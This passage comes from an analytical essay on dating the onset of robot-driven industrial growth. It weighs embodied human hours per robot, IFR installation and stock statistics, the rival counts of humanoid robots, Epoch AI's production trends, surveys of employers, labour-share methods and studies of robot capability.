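The solution is p = 8 and q = 4, so the robot embodies 100 + 160 + 40 = 300 human hours. If machines did all the assembly, the robot factory would have no workers, but each robot would still embody 200 hours. If the component makers then halved their own hours as well, the total would fall to about 118.

Some of these hours come from unexpected kinds of work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a mining company that buys lunch for its workers. The caterers' work is then an input to ore, but it is no longer needed once the miners leave.

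A fall in the human hours embodied in each robot could help date the onset of robot-driven growth. If hours per robot halve whenever robot output doubles, the industry grows without extra human work. If output doubles every two years but hours per robot take ten years to halve, the industry needs 16 times as many human hours after a decade. It would then be growing by drawing in workers from elsewhere, so a rapid rise in the number of robots would not be enough to show that robot-driven growth had begun.

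The test for onset has to exclude two false alarms. One is ordinary productivity growth, which at 3 per cent a year halves the hours per robot in 23 years, so the test needs a time limit. The other could come from AI-directed human labour. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work and better-run firms could together cut the hours per robot to a sixth while people still did the physical work, so the threshold has to be higher than a sixfold gain. A rule could therefore date the onset from the first time output rises eightfold within ten years without a rise in the total human hours behind it. In the example, the hours per robot would have to fall from 300 to under 40.

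The drawback is slow detection. Even if output doubled every year, an eightfold rise would take three years, and the detailed US table can be nine years out of date. The table also groups robots with other machinery, and a calculation from one country's table treats imported parts as if they were made with that country's own methods. A yearly survey of hours worked at robot makers and their main suppliers would be quicker, though it would miss the mines and power stations. Whoever ran it would also have to adjust for robot size, because a switch from heavy welding arms to small ones would cut the hours per robot even without any automation.

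### The people whom machines still need

The average hours of human work per robot do not show whether production could continue without that work. A robot might require only one hour, spent on repairs at a chip plant, and production might still stop without it. Cotra's milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, from *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), addresses this directly because it concerns what would happen if all humans died.

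Cotra expects that, besides keeping existing factories running, the machines would have to repair and replace power plants, mine quartz for new chips, and find other materials when supplies ran short. She counts only systems that are already in place. If people still built and maintained the power plants, an AI that could run robots to do that work would not qualify, since the robots might not exist. This criterion is useful for dating the onset because statistics cover what firms have installed, not abilities that are unused.

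In her later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applies her scale of adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI production, by which she means the whole chain of chips, chip factories, their equipment suppliers and power plants. If the chain would stop without the remaining human work, it has not reached adequacy, even if machines do 99.9 per cent of the work. The chain might also reach adequacy without anyone noticing, if people still worked 300 hours on each robot although machines could already do those jobs slowly and badly.

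Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point at which firing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25 per cent. She calls the figure arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity. The same threshold would work for factories, although nobody could fire every worker to test it. Strikes would give partial evidence, because they show how much a plant produces when its workers stay away.

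Cotra's proposal to track how many people the machines need partly overlaps with embodied hours. Making a million robots a year at 300 hours each would take about 167,000 full-time workers. But that is how many people firms would employ, and Cotra wants to know how many people could die without affecting the AIs. The number employed differs from the number needed if machines could take over some of the jobs, or if the remaining workers have skills that nobody else could learn in time. In her debate with Lee, she suggests starting with the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC and with power generation, and listing what people and machines do at each step.

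Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people would have to remain. Cotra imagines perhaps only thousands of unskilled workers, with cameras and earpieces, following an AI's instructions. Lee agrees that an AI could run a society this way well before robots could do everything, but he thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions. He also questions whether AI systems would have all the knowledge they needed. He suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is in workers' heads. In the NASA team's terms, the industry would have closure of matter and energy but not of information. Cotra replies that companies will have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that capable systems could recover the rest by trial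 and error. Counting the hours people work cannot settle this disagreement, because it gives an hour of carrying boxes the same weight as an hour of adjusting a machine that few people understand.

### Machines that do not look like robots

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the picture of robots building robots is misleading. In *Toward deep automation*, published in his newsletter AI Prospects, he argues that humanoid robots are too costly, clumsy and slow for mass production. A single robotic hand cost €110,000 in 2022. Factories do better with chains of simple devices that each make one motion. If a product takes 1,000 motions, and a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a general-purpose robot and works ten times as fast, a chain of these devices makes 1,000 times as many products as robots bought for the same money. Designing and building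 all these specialized machines is the bottleneck, and Drexler expects AI to ease it by taking over the design.

If he is right, robot counts could miss the onset, because industry could grow very fast with machines that statisticians don't classify as robots. Lee's test, which relies on humanoids, could miss it too. The hypothesis would still hold, since Davidson and Hadshar include "other physical actuators" alongside robots. The measure of human hours would also still work if it covered all production equipment, which the same input-output table allows, because the calculation does not depend on what the machines look like.

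However, closure could be harder to reach in Drexler's picture. A thousand different devices are likely to contain more types of part than a thousand identical robots, and each new type may need new tools. Drexler's solution is to design the machines around parts that standard equipment, such as computer-controlled cutting tools and 3D printers, can make. That would keep r low in the earlier formula.

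Drexler's argument is weaker on the work left for people. Putting together a one-off production line takes eyes, hands and improvisation. He considers such work very hard to automate but unimportant, because it is rare. It would not be rare in an economy whose equipment doubled every year, because each year people or machines would have to build as many production lines as already existed. If these tasks are as hard to automate as he thinks, they could keep the human hours behind each new machine from falling fast enough to sustain that growth.

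## Counting robots: what the industry's statistics show

Measuring the human hours behind each robot would take new surveys, but the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot makers' trade association, has counted the robots themselves for three decades. It published its latest figures in September 2026 in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The operational stock of industrial robots rose 9 per cent to 5 million by the end of 2025, and installations that year rose 11 per cent to just over 600,000.

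| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |
| Italy | 7,800 | −11% |
| World | about 602,000 | +11% |

World robot installations rose 11 per cent from 2024, an increase of almost 60,000, and China's installations rose by about the same number. Installations in the rest of the world stayed at about 248,000, rising in the United States and India and falling in Japan and the largest European markets. Because the overall increase came from one country's investment, it is weak evidence that industry everywhere has changed.

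### How the IFR makes its figures

Most major robot makers tell the IFR how many robots they installed, by country, industry and use, according to its yearbook, *World Robotics 2025* (Müller 2025). National associations send their own totals, which the IFR uses to check the makers' reports and fill gaps. Müller says the result covers almost all industrial robots. One possible gap is in China, where domestic makers installed 195,000 robots in 2025, nearly a third of the world total. The IFR gets data on these makers from a Chinese industry alliance that is legally allowed to report only on its members. Firms outside the alliance can report directly to the IFR, but if new firms neither joined the alliance nor reported directly, the count could miss a boom among them for a while.

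Many of the "installations" are shipments, because makers often know when a robot left their plant but not when it started work. A robot may spend months in a warehouse or with an integrator (a firm that builds robots into working production lines), and a reseller may send it abroad without telling the maker. If dealers stocked up because they expected a boom, the statistics would show installations rising that year, and might show them falling the next year even as factories put the stored robots to work.

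The stock is less direct still. Japan's robot association calculates its own, but for every other country the IFR adds up the installations of the last 12 years and assumes that every robot retires when it turns 12. If I is installations and S is the stock at the end of year t,

S(t) − S(t−1) = I(t) − I(t−12)

The yearbook puts the stock at 4,663,773 robots at the end of 2024. Growth of 9 per cent in 2025 added about 420,000, bringing the stock to 5.08 million. Factories installed 602,000 robots that year, so about 180,000 old ones must have been removed from the count. Most were removed because of the rule, whether or not they had stopped working.

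Under this rule, the stock can keep growing for years after installations have stopped growing. In 2024 installations rose by only 0.1 per cent, but the stock rose by 8.9 per cent, because the robots dropped from the count were installed when the industry was much smaller. If the world installed 602,000 robots every year from now on, the stock would still climb to 7.2 million, 42 per cent above its present level. So a record stock, or even several years of 9 per cent growth in the stock, is consistent with a robot industry that isn't growing.

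The assumed 12-year lifetime of a robot may also be wrong. Müller cites a pilot study from 2000 that suggested 15 years, while German and American tax rules write robots off over five or six, which is probably too short. Cheap robots, which have become more common, may last less than five years. At 600,000 installations a year, the stock would eventually reach 7.2 million if robots last 12 years, but 3 million if they last five.

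When installations grow very fast, the assumed lifetime of a robot hardly affects the estimated stock, because most robots are new. If installations had doubled every year for a long time, robots more than five years old would make up only about 3 per cent of the stock. An error in the assumed lifetime would matter more after a boom had ended. A factory could scrap its cheap robots after four years, and the IFR would go on counting them for another eight. Müller does not expect it to be possible to observe the real stock in the foreseeable future.

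### How far the stock trails the flow

At 9 per cent growth a year, the stock of robots doubles in eight years. It grew faster in the recent past, more than doubling in the seven years to 2025, and Davidson and Hadshar's earlier figure for the doubling time was six years.

Suppose robot-driven growth began in January 2026 and installations doubled every year. In the table, we assume that 250,000 old robots leave the count each year.

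| Year | Installations | Stock at year-end | Growth of stock | Doubling time of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.60 million | 5.1 million | 9% | 8.0 years |
| 2026 | 1.2 million | 6.0 million | 19% | 4.0 years |
| 2027 | 2.4 million | 8.2 million | 36% | 2.3 years |
| 2028 | 4.8 million | 12.8 million | 56% | 1.6 years |
| 2029 | 9.6 million | 22.1 million | 74% | 1.3 years |

The stock's doubling time falls below two years in the third year, 2028, when factories are installing eight times as many robots as in 2025. The exact number of retirements doesn't change the date, which would still be 2028 if factories never scrapped a robot.

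Publication adds to the delay. The IFR released its world figures for 2025 in late September 2026, though some countries' numbers come out sooner. In June, *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) gave a preliminary American figure of 38,000, close to the final one. On the September timetable, the first doubling of installations would appear in the figures released in September 2027, and the fast-growing stock in those released in September 2029, three years and nine months after the change began.

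A slower take-off would be even harder to see in the stock. If installations doubled every two years instead of every year, the stock's doubling time would fall towards two years but not reach it until 2037, when the last robots from before 2026 had dropped out of the 12-year sum. A test for the onset that required a doubling time below two years would never be met.

Installations respond at once but are erratic. At 2024's growth rate they would have taken almost 700 years to double, and at 2025's they would take less than seven. A single doubling could come from one country's subsidies or from dealers filling warehouses. Waiting for two doublings in a row seems the better rule, because it would filter out many such cases and, in the example, would still give a result in September 2028, a year before the stock did.

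The IFR does not expect this. It forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7 per cent a year. These forecasts draw partly on the opinions of robot makers and large customers. They are useful for judging what the industry is planning for, but they would probably miss a sudden break in the trend.

### Machines outside the count

To count as an industrial robot, a machine must be an arm or similar device that moves things, works automatically, can move along or around at least three axes, and can be reprogrammed and adapted to other jobs. This excludes many machines that do factory work. The IFR leaves out automated warehouse shelving and equipment that a larger machine controls, such as dedicated loaders for machine tools and devices that place components on circuit boards. But it includes the arms that handle silicon wafers in chip plants, because they have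 their own controllers. Drexler's single-motion devices would have too few axes to count.

The IFR counts mobile robots without arms separately, as service robots, even if they carry parts around a factory. When a mobile base has an arm on top, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the base as a service robot, so adding the two counts includes the same machine twice. An industrial arm that mixes drinks in a bar also appears in both counts.

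The service count is much less reliable. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), an IFR press release published by LiveNews.co.nz, reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Transport and logistics robots made up 117,500 of them, up 21 per cent. The figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers, with no adjustment for firms that did not respond. The sample changes every year, and the IFR strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. A doubling time calculated from the yearly totals would therefore partly reflect changes in which suppliers responded.

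A gap in the industrial count matters more for dating the onset. The IFR sorts robots by the industry that buys them, but robot making has no class of its own. The nearest class is industrial machinery, which also covers machine tools, food-processing equipment and tractors. The IFR withholds any figure based on fewer than four reports, to protect companies' secrets. Its public statistics therefore can't show how many robots are used to make robots.

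### Humanoids and the problem of rival counts

Humanoid robots are the most closely watched category and the hardest to count. The IFR first collected separate figures for them in early 2026. Its questionnaire, the *Humanoid Robot Survey*, covers machines that have a human-like torso, arms and senses, move on legs or wheels, and work without remote control. Robots above and below 140 cm are counted separately.

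The IFR counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids (those taller than 140 cm) for 2025. Its press release describes them as intended for commercial and professional work "beyond R&D and entertainment". But *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, as saying that many of them were not doing productive work. Their buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI. Carmakers were each trying out a few, or sometimes a few dozen. The press release also says that humanoids in use often need a remote human operator, even though the IFR's questionnaire rules out remote control. The number of autonomous humanoids at work is therefore probably below 7,000.

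Market researchers give higher figures for the same year. Omdia estimated about 13,000 shipments, according to TechNode (2026). Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, and IDC put shipments at about 18,000 in a report summarised by the Chinese news site Jiemian. Part of the gap is probably due to small humanoids, which the IFR's headline figure excludes. A stricter definition gives a much lower count. UBTech, a Chinese maker, counts only robots over 160 cm that are neither toys nor remote-controlled. According to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*, UBTech sold 1,079 of these in 2025 and says that no other company delivered more than 1,000.

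The estimates for the first half of 2026 are even further apart. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 shipped worldwide from one research firm, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and over 30,000 by Chinese makers alone from a Chinese industry alliance. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao Yifan, 2026), published the same day, cites the head of an industry body as saying that China had shipped more than 40,000.

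These gaps are large enough to create false alarms. Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. That is about three times its own 2025 figure of 16,000, a doubling time of about seven months, but about seven times the IFR's figure of 7,000, a doubling time of about four months. A forecasting question about humanoids therefore has to name one source and one definition, or its answer will depend on which source publishes first. Forecasts have the same problem. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of around 28,000 humanoids in all of 2026. By August, both Chinese industry bodies had announced higher figures for just six months.

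The counts do agree that growth is very fast. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that shipments in the first half of the year had risen by nearly 300 per cent, or almost fourfold, so they were doubling roughly every six months.

### Why Epoch AI distrusts its fastest trend

Denain and Rivière found the same six-month doubling time in the robot production estimates they published for Epoch AI in April 2026. The estimates covered five types of robot.

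| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The eight years for arms match the doubling time of the IFR's stock only by coincidence, since Epoch AI measured yearly production.

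Denain and Rivière give two reasons for doubting the humanoid trend. First, the numbers are tiny, and growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is far easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Second, most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, so present sales are poor evidence of demand for robots that do useful work. A laboratory may not need more humanoids once it has a few to study, whereas a factory that saved money with ten might order a thousand.

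They do not dismiss the trend altogether, because humanoid shipments are growing faster than those of many other products did at a similar stage, and without much investment in automated production lines, which could come if the robots prove useful. Counterpoint's figures for early 2026 give this some support. Manufacturing accounted for 13 per cent of humanoid shipments and warehousing and logistics for 5 per cent, and both shares had risen, so industrial use was growing faster than the total. These industrial humanoids are the part of the count worth following, but 18 per cent of 22,000 is only about 4,000 robots, in a half-year when factories probably installed some 300,000 ordinary industrial ones.

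Denain and Rivière have more confidence in the trend for quadrupeds, whose customers use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers have undercut Boston Dynamics, the American pioneer, by over 90 per cent, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600. The demand is real, but it is mostly for monitoring sites, so quadruped production could double many times without much reducing the human labour that goes into a new factory.

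Extending all these trends to 2031 gives 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These are best read as totals of all the robots made by then, because yearly production of wheeled robots would reach only about 108 million in 2031 if it kept doubling every three and a half years. Denain and Rivière call the humanoid figure much more speculative than the others.

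### Units, value or work

The total number of robots produced is useless for dating the onset of robot-driven industrial growth, because robotic arms are such a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the world made nearly 50 million robots in 2025, almost all of them vacuum cleaners, other small wheeled machines or drones. If production of robotic arms doubled in a year, the total would rise by about 1 per cent. The extra 570,000 arms would go unnoticed beside the some 12 million units that ordinary growth in wheeled robots and drones adds each year.

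Weighting each robot by its price is better, since a factory arm costs far more than a vacuum cleaner. The IFR values a year's installations of industrial robots at $16.7 billion. If that refers to the 542,000 installed in 2024, the average is about $31,000 each. Counterpoint's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* puts humanoid sales in 2025 at just over $500 million, which is also about $31,000 for each of the 16,000 robots. Humanoids were therefore worth about 3 per cent as much as industrial robots, almost the same ratio as by number. Humanoid prices vary widely, though. UBTech's full-size humanoids brought in $118 million, or about $109,000 each, which gave the company nearly a quarter of the revenue from 7 per cent of the robots.

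Value is a poor measure of growth because prices fall as production grows. If the price of a robot drops by 90 per cent, buyers can install ten times as many for the same money, and a count by value shows no growth. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper as their makers gain experience, so value would understate growth just when it was fastest. Statisticians could correct for this by valuing every year's robots at the prices of one fixed year. They would then have to decide how much of a new model's price reflects better performance, which is difficult for machines that change every few months.

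To fit the definition of robot-driven growth, a count should weight robots by the work they do, measured in the hours people would need to produce the same output. Suppose an industrial arm runs 6,000 hours a year at the pace of two people, while a humanoid runs 500 hours of trials at half a person's pace. The 602,000 arms installed in 2025 would then do the equivalent of about 7.2 billion hours of human work a year, and 16,000 humanoids about 4 million. The arms would do 1,800 times as much work, though there are only 38 times as many of them. These running hours and speeds are invented, but the real ones could easily differ by as much. Weighting by work would also exclude humanoids that dance at trade fairs, and the total would rise if the same machines moved to full shifts on a production line.

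Even then, only some of the work would be evidence that robot-driven growth has begun. In 2024 the car and electronics industries took 47 per cent of new industrial robots. A robot that welds car doors adds to car output, but robot-driven growth depends on robots that make machine tools, motors, power equipment and other robots. The most informative total would therefore count the hours of human work that machines replace in making production equipment, including equipment that the IFR does not class as robots.

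The IFR cannot supply that number. It asks makers what each robot is for, such as arc welding or stacking pallets, but not how long it runs or how many people would do the same job. A maker that ships to a dealer may not know which factory has the robot. The factories would have to provide those figures.

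## Surveys and task studies: what share of factory work machines do

Several organisations ask employers how much of their work machines do. One might use the answers to date the onset, taking it as the point when machines do 90 per cent of factory work, but would first have to decide whether that means 90 per cent of tasks, of the hours people used to spend on them, or of what factories now pay for machines and people.

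### One factory, several answers

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 pumps a week. People once did all eight tasks involved, which took 1,000 hours a week. Machines have since taken over four of them.

| Task | Hours people once worked per week | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 200 | Machines |
| Drilling | 150 | Machines |
| Welding | 250 | Machines |
| Painting | 100 | Machines |
| Loading parts | 120 | People |
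| Fitting cables | 80 | People |
| Inspection | 60 | People |
| Packing | 40 | People |

Machines do half of the tasks, but those tasks once took up 70 per cent of the hours people worked. The share by cost must also include two new tasks, programming and repairing the machines, which take people 100 hours a week at $40 an hour. The other 300 human hours cost $30 each, so the factory pays people $13,000 a week. If the machines cost $7,000 a week, their share of the total cost is 35 per cent.

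The two new tasks bring the list to ten and lower the machines' share by number from 50 to 40 per cent. If the manager listed cutting, drilling and welding as a single task called metalwork, the share would drop to 25 per cent. The share by cost is flawed in a different way, because it falls when machines get cheaper. If their price halved, the share would fall from 35 to 21 per cent, even though nothing on the factory floor had changed.

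The best of these measures is the number of hours people once spent on the tasks machines now do, and it fits the idea of weighting robots by the work they do. But it becomes less useful as products change. Nobody has ever etched a computer chip by hand, for example, so there are no former human hours to count. New tasks are common. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) report in *Automation and New Tasks* that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

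### What employers report

Employers' estimates are the most direct measure. In the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, employers estimated that people alone do 47 per cent of tasks, technology alone does 22 per cent, and the two together do 30 per cent. They expected each share to be about a third by 2030. The survey covered over 1,000 employers with 14 million workers in 55 economies. The Forum publishes a new edition roughly every two years.

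The employers were planning for far less than robot-driven growth. They expected technology's share to rise by about 2.4 percentage points a year, which would bring it to 90 per cent in about 2053. They also expected robots and autonomous systems to remove about 5 million more jobs than they create by 2030, equal to 0.4 per cent of the 1.18 billion workers whose occupations the data cover.

But the employers' estimates are a weak guide to factories. The averages cover banks and hospitals as well as manufacturers, "technology" includes software, and each employer decides what counts as a task. The World Economic Forum also warns that the shares don't measure how much work gets done. An industry could double its output every year while machines and people kept the same shares of tasks, so a threshold of 90 per cent on this survey could miss the onset of robot-driven growth.

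Governments ask the narrower question of whether a business has robots at all. *The Robots Nobody Bought*, an essay in the newsletter The Body Problem, compares two US Census Bureau datasets. The 2023 round of the Annual Business Survey covered 4.9 million firms, of which 1.3 per cent used robots in production. Among manufacturers, 8.3 per cent used robots, while 30 per cent used other specialised equipment. This supports Drexler's view that counting robots leaves out much of the machinery that does factory work.

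The share of firms with robots has hardly changed. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms*, by Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, found the same 1.3 per cent in the survey's 2018 round. But the number of robots may still have grown, because a carmaker that goes from ten robots to 10,000 counts as one firm throughout.

The Economic Census, which covers manufacturing plants rather than firms, shows that robots are concentrated in large plants. In 2022, according to *The Robots Nobody Bought*, 6.4 per cent of US manufacturing plants had robots, and those plants employed a quarter of all manufacturing workers. The rate was 1.6 per cent among plants with five workers or fewer and 41 per cent among those with a thousand or more. In transport equipment, which includes cars, 49 per cent of workers were at a plant with robots. A single robot in a plant of 2,000 people puts all 2,000 in the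 count, so this figure does not mean that robots did half the work.

A threshold of robots in 90 per cent of plants might never be met, even during explosive growth, because an industry could grow through huge new plants while small workshops carried on without robots. Spending on robots is a more useful measure because it has no upper limit. US manufacturers spent $3.9 billion on robotic equipment in 2022, about 0.15 per cent of the value they added that year. If that spending doubled several times in a few years, it would be an early sign of change, but would not show whether the robots were making production equipment or cars.

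The U.S. Census Bureau's data on factory robots arrive late, with the 2022 results released in August 2025. Plants report how many robots they have in operation, how many they bought that year and what they spent, according to the Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025). The response rate was 60 per cent, and the Bureau calls the results experimental. Its tables give the share of plants with robots, the share of workers at those plants, and spending, but not the number of robots. The *Annual Survey of Manufactures Industrial Robotic Equipment* has yearly figures for 2018 to 2021, which shows that the Bureau can collect the data more often than once every five years.

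### What wages reveal about tasks

Statisticians can also look for the effects of automation in the wages an industry pays. As in the growth models, labour's share of value added (what an industry earns beyond the cost of its materials and other purchases) should fall when machines take over tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo work backwards from that share to the change in who does the tasks. In their model, labour's share λ is

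λ = 1 / (1 + [(1−Γ)/Γ]·(r/w)^(1−σ))

where Γ is roughly the share of tasks that people do, and w and r are the costs of labour and capital, each adjusted for its productivity. The exponent contains σ, the elasticity of substitution from the growth models, which Acemoglu and Restrepo set at 0.8. If σ were exactly one, labour's share of income would equal its share of tasks.

Suppose labour's share of an industry is 60 per cent, and wages then rise by 10 per cent relative to the rental price of capital. If people and machines keep the same tasks, the formula predicts that labour's share will rise to 60.5 per cent. If it falls to 57 per cent instead, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the 3.5-point difference to a change in the tasks that people do.

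The result is a net figure, so new tasks for people can hide the effect of automation. To separate the two, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that an industry does not automate and create new tasks at the same time. They average each industry's changes over five years, then count a fall as automation and a rise as new tasks. If an industry does both within five years, the method understates both.

They estimate that from 1947 to 1987, automation cut the demand for labour in the US economy by 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. From 1987 to 2017, automation cut it by 0.70 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 per cent. In manufacturing, automation cut labour demand by about 1.1 per cent a year over the second period, or about 30 per cent in total. At that rate, automation would take around 200 years to cut it by 90 per cent, even with no new tasks.

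This method covers every kind of machine, and it needs only industry accounts that governments already publish. It also measures what firms do, whereas the employers' survey records opinions. But it assumes competitive markets, so a rise in profit margins can look like automation. The five-year averaging would also make a sudden change look gradual.

A steep fall in labour's share does not prove that robot-driven growth has begun either. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite data showing that labour's share in American agriculture fell from 33 to 17 per cent between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced farmhands. Much of the economy then shifted from farming to industry, which needed more labour, and total demand for labour grew. A rule that dated the onset to when labour's share halved in one large sector would have given a false alarm a century before the first industrial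 robot.

### Rating jobs by what robots might do

While surveys and wages show what machines already do, other studies try to rate what machines could do, usually with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks and abilities that each occupation requires. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) used a language model to score how closely each of 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping or planning a path, relates to each of 52 human abilities, such as finger dexterity. They then averaged the scores for each of 774 occupations, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most in that occupation. Pile-driver operators had the highest exposure score. Construction and factory jobs as groups scored about one standard deviation above the average.

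An earlier index, *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), puts physical work at the other end, with maintenance, agriculture and construction among the least exposed kinds of work. It applies Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with movement and handling that people find easy. The two rankings can both be reasonable, because the first shows which jobs involve tasks robots are meant to do, while this one shows which jobs are easy to automate.

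Neither ranking could show when robot-driven growth began. Sartor and colleagues describe their scores as a ranking and an upper bound, and leave out what robots can currently do, what they cost and whether anyone uses them. They also rescale the scores so that the average is always zero. The index would not change even if robots became twice as capable next year. The same paper describes a more promising approach by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, who in 2026 rated whether robots that had already been demonstrated could perform each physical task in O*NET. If researchers repeated those ratings every year, they could track robots' ability to do these tasks as it rose.

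### Epoch AI's test of five industrial tasks

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, Epoch AI, February 2026) examines the evidence for each of a small number of selected tasks. It covers robots that can perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, which repeat a programmed motion.

Rivière and Denain rate robots' progress on each task on a five-step scale. At the "early research stage", robots have managed only fragments of the task. At "significant limits in lab", they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. At "validated in lab", they have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled conditions. "Pilot deployment" means real use in a limited area or role, and "production deployment" means commercial use with proven economic value.

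| Industrial task | Rating in February 2026 | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positions planks of one type while a person drives the screws |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | A robot inserts four types of rigid connector without failure, at 27 seconds each, but not inside a case |
| Insert small objects such as keys | Significant limits in lab | Robots use keys and lace shoes, typically 3–5 times slower than people |
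| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | A humanoid works for an hour with about 95% accuracy, four times slower than a person |
| Pick and place items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Warehouse robots exceed 99% reliability at close to human speed |

Of the five tasks, robots are most advanced at the one in warehouses and least advanced at assembly, which they would have to master to build other robots. One exception is at the Chinese battery maker CATL, which uses humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs and reports 99 per cent reliability at human speed.

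Rivière and Denain see transfer, a robot's ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining, as a bigger obstacle than speed. Speed matters less because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Most demonstrations show a robot trained on one task in one setting, and Rivière and Denain advise against assuming transfer that nobody has shown.

Robot-driven growth may not need much transfer, and poor transfer would hold back the expansion of industry more than its daily running. If engineers built identical factories, a robot trained for one position could fill the same position in all of them. Rivière and Denain accept that a factory can manage without transfer if its designers arrange everything around the robots. But each factory stands on a different site, construction sites change every day, and repairs vary too.

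It would also leave people to set up the robots. *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*, an essay from the American think tank FAI, says that installation and set-up cost more than the robot itself, because a programmed arm needs every part to arrive in exactly the same position. *The Robots Nobody Bought* describes an integrator spending three weeks teaching one robot to find a part. At that rate, installing a million robots a year would take about 60,000 people working full-time, and doubling installations would double that number. A fall in set-up hours per robot could be a useful early sign that this limit was easing, but none of the surveys described above publishes that figure.

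Rivière and Denain are unsure how much manufacturing would change if robots improved. People still do nearly all sewing, most of the assembly of car wiring, and much of the welding inside ships. They also grind excess metal off castings, because each casting comes out slightly different. The think tank's essay gives these examples as reasons to doubt the view that factories have already given the repetitive work to simple machines and the thinking to people, leaving few jobs that need skilled hands.

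### Results since the summer of 2026

Robots have since become better at transferring skills to new settings. In August, Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026) reported in *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?* that adding a limited number of human demonstrations to a robot's training data could nearly double its performance in unfamiliar environments. In September, the American company Figure published a larger test, summarised in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). Its humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

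That is a big improvement in the ability that Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck. A factory could not use a robot that fails 44 per cent of the time, but homes vary more than factories do.

The factory results are more reliable but much narrower. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that a robot at a Chinese electronics manufacturer completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. If the tasks were independent and the company did not pick its best day, the true error rate was probably below about 0.13 per cent. Another robot of the same model tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, while a worker takes about 18.

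Garment robots made by the company Aitu succeeded in separating pieces of fabric 97 per cent of the time, for one type of product and fabric. At that success rate, a robot handling 300 pieces an hour would leave nine for a person to sort out. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids still could not run an entire production flow without people.

Aitu's robots are also slow. In June, its chief executive told 潮新闻 (Tide News) that they worked at 20 to 30 per cent of human efficiency and only loaded and unloaded material (*人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？*, 2026). Yet the company expects a robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. A robot running day and night at a quarter of a worker's pace would do three quarters of that worker's daily output. To pay for itself in 18 months, it would have to cost less than about 14 months of the worker's wages. Firms may therefore start buying such robots well before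 the robots match people's efficiency.

Lists of difficult tasks go out of date quickly. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* set challenges in September 2025 that robots met within months. He had thought using a key would require a sense of touch, but robots learned to do it from video alone. However, a robot that passes a test once may not be reliable enough to do a job. According to Rivière and Denain, the robots that met many of these challenges succeeded only about 52 per cent of the time on average.

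### Whether 90 per cent would come before or after faster growth

Robots would probably reach a given threshold of capability before growth sped up, because firms need time to buy and install them. If the robots cost too much, they could reach the threshold without growth speeding up. Sartor and colleagues cite a computer vision study by Svanberg and others, which found that only a minority of the tasks exposed to AI would be worth automating at current costs.

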